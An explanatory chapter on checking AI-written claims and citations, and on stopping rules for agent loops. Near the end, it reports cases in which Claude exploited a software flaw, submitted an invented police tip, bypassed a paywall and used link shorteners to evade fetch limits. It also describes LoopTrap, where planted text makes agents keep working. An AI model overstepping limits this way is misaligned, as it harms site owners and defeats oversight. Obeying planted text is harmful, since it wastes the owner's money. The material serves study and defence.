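In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten search-based systems cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% were apparently invented. These links did not work, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of them. The archive is incomplete, so a few may once have been real.

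Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker to use while revising their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, also used the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. This failure resembled that of the models that resubmitted an unchanged draft to a word counter. The checker could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment.

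A link checker also accepts any page that loads, so a model that must replace a dead link can satisfy the checker with a working link to an irrelevant page.

Invented references have reached published research. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references have no match in any catalogue, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references over the level before chatbots became common. They estimate that four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That August, the estimated rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology archive, to 1.91% on SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law.

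Human review stopped few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them got past the moderators of arXiv, a large archive of scientific papers. When bioRxiv papers with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports an audit of biomedical papers that found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

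These audits are only as accurate as their checkers. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were invented. Fixing faults in how the software extracted and classified references lowered the figure to about 0.14%. At that rate, a checker that catches every invented reference but wrongly flags 1% of real ones would flag about 14 invented and 100 real references in every 10,000. A person therefore has to check each flagged reference before anyone draws a conclusion from it.

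Invented material may be becoming less common in court filings. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 court cases involving such material. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, which Charlotin credits to better models and tools. But his database can include only cases in which the court noticed the problem, and courts notice a citation to a nonexistent case more easily than a misdescription of a real one.

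### Sources that do not support the claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with links. A program tested each link, and a model judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the claim. The table shows percentages for six of the models, all now at least a generation old.

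| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would therefore learn little about whether the claims are right. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked.

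Some of the failures may come from the measurement method, which is strict. The program applies a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the link was perhaps never meant to cover. The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures. Rao and colleagues quote much higher accuracy, 78% to 94%, from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), an earlier comparison of research assistants. In *DealsFlow*, where people did the rating, the sources fully supported 84.2% of 240 claims and at least partly supported 93.3%, but 14 of the 20 reports still needed a correction.

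Most claims that fail these checks are overstated. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back medical claims with word-for-word quotations. The quotations fully supported only 33.8% to 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model, but they rarely contradicted a claim or were irrelevant to it. The most common correction in *DealsFlow* was also to qualify an overstated claim, such as "halves the life of a bearing".

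Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where such errors enter. They studied three systems in which some models search and take notes while another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Models that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In one of the systems, NVIDIA's AI-Q, a model that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Around 31% of these errors were statements that the notes did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited notes and giving it the original passages instead of summaries increased the share of supported claims by five percentage points.

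A separate check with the source in view can remove many of these errors. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how well current systems judge whether earlier papers had already studied a question. The systems claimed 38 times that a supplied paper was a near match, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones, so they could detect most of their overstatements but had not done so while writing. Keeping only the claims that passed the systems' own checks would have raised the share of correct claims from 32% to 64%.

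A legal brief can both invent cases and misrepresent real ones. The best-known brief with invented cases, from *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, contained ten of them. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) also lists seven real decisions that the brief misrepresented, which a lookup would not have caught because those cases exist.

A revision can also remove the evidence of an error without correcting the error. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants complained that a brief contained invented quotations and legal claims. The next day, the other side's lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. A program that searches for quoted text would have rejected the first version and accepted the second.

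### Sources that support a false claim

Comparing a claim with its source cannot reveal an error in the source. A source can exist and support the claim but still be wrong, as with the paper in which Erdős misstated Problem 75.

*CompareDR* (2026) therefore has its judge decide separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The judge may use other evidence only for the second question. This also covers the reverse case, in which a true claim has a bad citation and needs a new source instead of new wording.

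A legal citation can fail in the same way if a higher court has since overturned the decision, even when the decision is real and supports the lawyer's point. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake to a check. A free lookup shows whether a case exists, and a careful reading shows whether it supports the point. Finding out whether it has been overturned requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision.

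### Choosing which claims to check

Checking everything can cost more than it saves. A check is worth making when

p × h × d > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, h the harm if a wrong claim stays in, d the chance that the check catches the error, and c the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the expected benefit. The table applies this to the bridge paragraph, using invented estimates that a writer might make before checking anything.

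| Claim | p | h | d | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 study exists | 10% | £400 | 95% | £38.00 | £0.10 | £37.90 |
| Salt halves the life of a bearing | 30% | £200 | 80% | £48.00 | £15.00 | £33.00 |
| The council used these words | 10% | £300 | 95% | £28.50 | £0.10 | £28.40 |
| The weekly cost is £240,000 | 5% | £100 | 99% | £4.95 | £0.01 | £4.94 |
| The bridge last closed in 2011 | 20% | £50 | 60% | £6.00 | £2.00 | £4.00 |
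| The closure put two shops out of business | 50% | £500 | 5% | £12.50 | £40.00 | −£27.50 |

The claim about the shops is the most likely to be wrong and would do the most harm if it were. It is also the only claim not worth checking, because the check would almost never settle it. That is a reason to rewrite the claim, which takes very little effort.

With a small budget, the writer should start with the checks with the most benefit per pound, which here are the calculator, the database and the search of the notice. Checking that a study exists before reading it can also save money. The formula leaves out false alarms. If a check often rejects true claims, the cost of needless changes belongs on the right-hand side.

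A model's confidence alone is a poor guide to which claims to check, because it is at best an estimate of p. A writer with £40 who checks the least certain claim first spends the whole budget checking the claim about the shops, for an expected benefit of £12.50. The other five checks together cost £17.21 and have an expected benefit of £125.45. Even if the model gave a 99% probability that the study exists, and that estimate were accurate, looking it up would cost £0.10 and have an expected benefit of £3.80.

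The estimate of p is often bad as well. Llama 65B listed names that it would have ruled out if asked about each one separately, and ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a question contained. Invented references can also look unusually convincing. Zhao and colleagues found that when such references name real researchers, those researchers have 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. It is safer to estimate p from past error rates for the type of claim, such as quotations, figures or references.

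### Wrong pages, copied pages and misread pages

Search can return the kind of error it is supposed to catch, because the results can include unsupported AI answers. In 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited a case that did not exist. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

Anyone who wants a false claim to pass can publish a web page that supports it. The page may also contain instructions for the checking model. *CompareDR* prompts its judge to ignore instructions inside sources, but the judge may still follow them.

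Several pages may also share one origin. If a newspaper, two blogs and a local directory all took the date of the bridge closure from one press release, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the press release alone. The audit by Zhao and colleagues has this weakness. When their databases lacked a title, they accepted it if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference could pass once enough authors had copied it. It is therefore better to trace a claim to its earliest source and then look for evidence that does not depend on that source than to count pages.

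Even when it has the right page, a model usually has to judge whether a passage supports the claim, so the check is only partly external. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a model's verdicts on short quotations agreed with two human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other. Hirsch and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to find the relevant passages in a system's notes and name the type of error. Its label matched the human label for 76% of 50 sentences. Shorter passages and simpler questions probably make the verdict more reliable, which is a further reason to split a text before checking it.

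### When no check is available

A loop that can only accept or reject has no good way to handle the claim about the shops. The judge in *CompareDR* can also return "insufficient material", and under its instructions, failing to obtain a source does not count as contradicting the claim. A revision loop that receives this verdict can stop searching and change the sentence.

The simplest change is to delete the claim, as Chain-of-Verification often does in effect. If the claim matters, the writer can reduce it to the part that somebody has checked, or attribute it to a named person who holds it. Readers who will act on the claim also need to know what remains unknown. Adding "may have" alone does not tell them whether the evidence is conflicting, weak or missing.

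A sentence can still imply a claim after the writer has removed it. "The bridge closed in 2011, and two shops on Bridge Street closed the following year" contains only facts that a register and a news report confirm, but most readers will assume that the bridge's closure caused the shops to close. The writer should either add that nobody has established why the shops closed or leave out the shops.

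## Agents that keep running: missing limits, unreachable goals and attacks

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result. It often runs with nobody watching. If neither the model nor the surrounding program ends the run, the agent keeps calling models and tools, and its owner keeps paying for them.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, treat endless running as a software fault that developers can find before release. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a route through the program from a step's output back to the same step. Agents need such paths, so a loop counts as a fault only if repeating it uses up resources or lengthens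 the stored conversation, and no reliable limit stops it.

Their scanner reads a project's code without running it. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops, so the scanner checks only whether a costly path can repeat and whether a limit applies to it. It covered 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that use at least one of eight common agent frameworks. The first pass found 340 suspicious loops in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out the ones that looked harmless, leaving 74. The researchers read the code for these and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects.

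That is 0.7% of the projects, but the true share is probably higher. When Hou and colleagues repeated the filtering step, GPT-5.5 kept only 64 of the 68 faults in one run and 60 in another. They also checked the alerts of two other methods and found seven faults that the scanner had missed. The 68 faults are places where nothing would stop a runaway agent, rather than 68 observed cases of an agent running away.

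A quarter of the faults were retry loops. In a project called LiteRAG, the program requests a plan from a model and repeats the request if the plan is malformed or rejected. It has no limit on the number of requests, so it will loop forever if the model cannot produce an acceptable plan. In an NVIDIA example project, when the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calls the model again, so each failure makes the next request longer.

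### A loop that only the model can end

The main example in *When Agents Do Not Stop* comes from a project called bisheng. In simplified form, the code does this:

```
finish_reason = none
while finish_reason is none or "tool_calls":
    reply = model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for each tool call in reply:
        if it is a web search:
            add the reply and a tool message to messages
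        else:
            leave the inner loop
return reply
```

Every reply has a label, `finish_reason`, showing why it ended. Suppose a user asks when the bridge last closed. The model requests a web search, so the label is "tool_calls". The program adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this each time the model requests another search, and the loop ends only when the model replies without requesting a tool.

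Models usually do that after a few searches, so the code may work for months. But when a search for a later closure finds nothing, the model can always search again. The program also leaves the inner loop if the model requests only some other tool, but this exit doesn't help, because the program adds nothing to the conversation and sends the model exactly the same messages again.

Agent frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers sometimes omit them or put them in the wrong place. Suppose a writing agent may take at most ten turns per call, and an evaluator calls it again after every rejection. The counter starts from zero on each call, so after 1,000 rejections the agent has taken up to 10,000 turns without exceeding its limit. An effective limit would have to count the rejections, or the turns across the whole task.

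The scan excludes loops whose only problem is a lack of progress, because the code doesn't show whether the drafts are improving. A loop with a limit of 1,000 rounds passes the scan even if it produces the same draft 1,000 times. The word-count runs that kept returning identical drafts would also have passed, since all had a limit.

Hou and colleagues advise developers to limit the number of turns in every run, cap retries, add timeouts and restrict the conversation's size. They also want frameworks to apply default budgets to the whole feedback path, so that safety does not depend on developers remembering an optional setting.

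### Planted text that keeps an agent working

Most agents judge for themselves whether a task is complete, based on everything they have read, including web pages, documents and shared tools that strangers wrote. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether text planted in such material can persuade an agent that its task is unfinished. The attacker's only aim is to make the agent work longer at its owner's expense, so a user who looks only at the final answer might not notice the attack.

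The tests used eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 tasks that need several steps and tools. With fixed texts, agents took an average of 2.33 times as many steps as usual. With texts that an automated system adapted to the model and the task, they took an average of 3.57 times as many, and 25 times as many in the worst case. With the adapted texts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, at about 2.5 times as many steps as usual, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest, at 4.3 times.

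An average increase of 3.6 times is costly but far from an endless run. The system that adapted the texts could make up to 20 rounds of attempts on each task and study how the agent responded. A real attacker would need a similar agent to practise on, which they might not have. The tools were also simulated and returned generated results instead of real web pages.

The attack was less effective on tasks with a checkable ending, such as maths problems, than on open-ended ones. Xu and colleagues also describe external validation (tests, known answers or human approval) as more robust than an agent's own judgement, though it suits only tasks whose results someone can check.

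A simple step limit also helps with open-ended tasks, because the planted text doesn't affect the step count. But the limit has to be close to normal use. If a task usually takes eight steps, a limit of 16 allows at most twice the usual number, while a limit of 200 would allow the full 25-fold increase.

### What each stopping rule can detect

| Rule | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
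| Limit on rounds | a loop that passes the counter too often | a single round that never ends; whether one more round would have worked |
| Limit on time | a call that hangs, or too many rounds | whether a slow run was getting somewhere |
| Limit on money | rounds that grow more expensive | waste below the limit |
| No improvement over several rounds | a score that has levelled off | errors in the score itself |
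| Repeated draft | exact repeats and cycles | the same failed idea in new words |
| Rollback to the best version | a draft that scores worse than an earlier one | whether the best-scoring draft is any good |
| Outside completion test | whether the draft passes the test | requirements that the test leaves out |
| Handover to a person | contradictory or unclear requirements | errors that the person overlooks |

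A limit on rounds is a poor substitute for a limit on spending, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model each round. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes a total of 110,000 tokens over ten rounds and 10.1 million over 100 rounds, which costs about 92 times as much before any discount for repeated text.

Rollback prevents a bad revision from replacing a better draft but, unlike the other rules, does not end the loop. Both rollback and the no-improvement rule need a score that is higher for better drafts. If the score comes from a model that has read planted text, the attack can distort these rules too.

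### The rules in CyberCorrect

Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, combine several of these rules in a loop for reasoning problems. After each draft, the system computes an error score from 0 to 1:

s = 0.4 × disagreement + 0.35 × doubt + 0.25 × broken step

Disagreement is the share of five separately generated answers that differ from the most common one. Doubt is one minus the model's stated confidence in its least certain step. The last term is 1 if the model finds a step that does not follow from the one before, and 0 otherwise. All three come from the model itself, so the method is self-correction in the narrow sense.

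The loop then applies four rules:

- If the score changes by less than 0.05, it stops and returns the current draft.
- If the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, it stops and returns the draft with the lowest error score.
- If the score rises by more than 0.1, it restores the previous draft and continues.
- After three revisions, it stops.

The algorithm labels the first outcome "converged", which means only that the score has stopped changing. A draft whose score stayed at 0.8, a severe error on the system's scale, would still end the loop with that label.

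The loop also does not always return its best draft. Suppose the first draft scores 0.70 and the three revisions score 0.30, 0.38 and 0.46, with a different answer each time. No change is small enough to count as converged, and neither rise is large enough to trigger a rollback. The loop therefore reaches its limit and returns the draft that scored 0.46 instead of the better one that scored 0.30. The published algorithm also mistakenly leaves the diagnosis unchanged when a rollback restores the old draft and its score, so the next repair instruction can describe a fault in the discarded draft.

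On 440 reasoning tasks that the researchers built, the system answered 79.8% correctly, compared with 58.4% for a single answer. Only a small part of that gain came from the stopping rules. Accuracy was 76.7% without them and 77.1% without just the rollback. Raising the limit from one revision to two added 4.8 points, and raising it to three added another 1.6, but raising it to four lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

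The full system made 14.7 model calls per task on average, but the only majority vote in the comparison used five answers, so a vote over 15 might have closed some of the gap. Wu and colleagues say they use control theory as a vocabulary for design and do not prove that the loop converges.

### A combined rule

A loop with an outside check can avoid these faults by keeping each draft together with its own score and report, and by distinguishing three ways of ending:

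```
draft = write(task); best = none; seen = empty; stalled = 0
loop:
    if the model reports a fault in the task:
        return "cannot decide"
    result = outside_check(draft)
    if result is a pass:      return "accepted", draft
    if result is no verdict:  return "cannot decide", draft
    if best is none or result.score > best.score:
        best = draft with its score and report; stalled = 0
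    else:
        stalled = stalled + 1
    if draft is in seen, or stalled = 3, or any limit is reached:
        return "best draft, criterion unmet", best
    add draft to seen
    draft = revise(task, best)
```

"Accepted" means the draft passed the check, so it is only as reliable as the check. "Best draft, criterion unmet" means the check rejected every draft, and the user gets the one that came closest. "Cannot decide" means the question goes to a person, either because no source can settle a claim, such as why the two shops closed, or because the task contradicts itself. If a program reports all three as "finished", the user can't tell whether the result passed the check or was abandoned.

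The bridge summary, for example, must have exactly 100 words, and its score is its distance from 100. The first three drafts have 88, 93 and 109 words. The rule keeps the 93-word draft as the best and revises it again. If the model repeats its overcorrection, the 109-word draft returns word for word, and the loop ends after three revisions instead of eight. The user receives the 93-word draft, clearly labeled as too short.

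The no-improvement rule is better left out when a check returns only "right" or "wrong", because without a score the loop would always stop after the fourth failed draft. The loop could also respond to a repeated draft by clearing the conversation or trying another model before stopping. The limits on time and money need a separate program that can interrupt the loop, because a loop stuck on a hanging call never reaches the line that checks them.

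### Working around a restriction

An agent that cannot reach its goal by permitted means may reach it by forbidden ones, and a longer loop gives it more opportunities. Suppose no permitted route exists, and in each round the agent has a 1% chance of finding and using a forbidden one. The chance that it has done so is about 10% after ten rounds and 63% after 100. The same calculation applies to a loop that can end only in a false acceptance.

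Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own tool for fetching web pages

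Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. These examples do not show how often a blocked model behaves this way or how often it stops.

One case that fits the third kind involved vote counts from the state of Georgia. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, Claude requested a token to query a dashboard whose data is normally for sale. No one had authorised this. Claude did not access or change any voter registration records.

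A completion test that checked only the figures would probably have accepted them, because the figures were correct. The criterion therefore has to include the restriction, and the check needs a record of the agent's actions as well as the result.

For some actions, a check at the end of the round is too late. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one of the forms was an invented tip to the police. Rolling back to an earlier draft cannot take back a message that somebody has received. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier check for attempts to escape a test environment. A classifier examines the model's action before the tool runs and, if it flags the action, blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also cut web access in all its internal tests.

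*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models on 14 September. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody has measured its effect. The nearest evidence is from the contradictory programming tests, where permission to report a fault helped some models much more than others.

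The rule also depends on the model recognising a restriction. A fee for data is easy to recognise, but a tool that refuses to fetch a page may be enforcing a policy or may be broken, and a link shortener gets past the refusal in either case. An agent that cannot tell whether the refusal is a policy or a fault should return "cannot decide" and name the page it could not open. A person can then fix the tool, buy the data or confirm that the page is off limits, which they could not do if told only that the task had failed.
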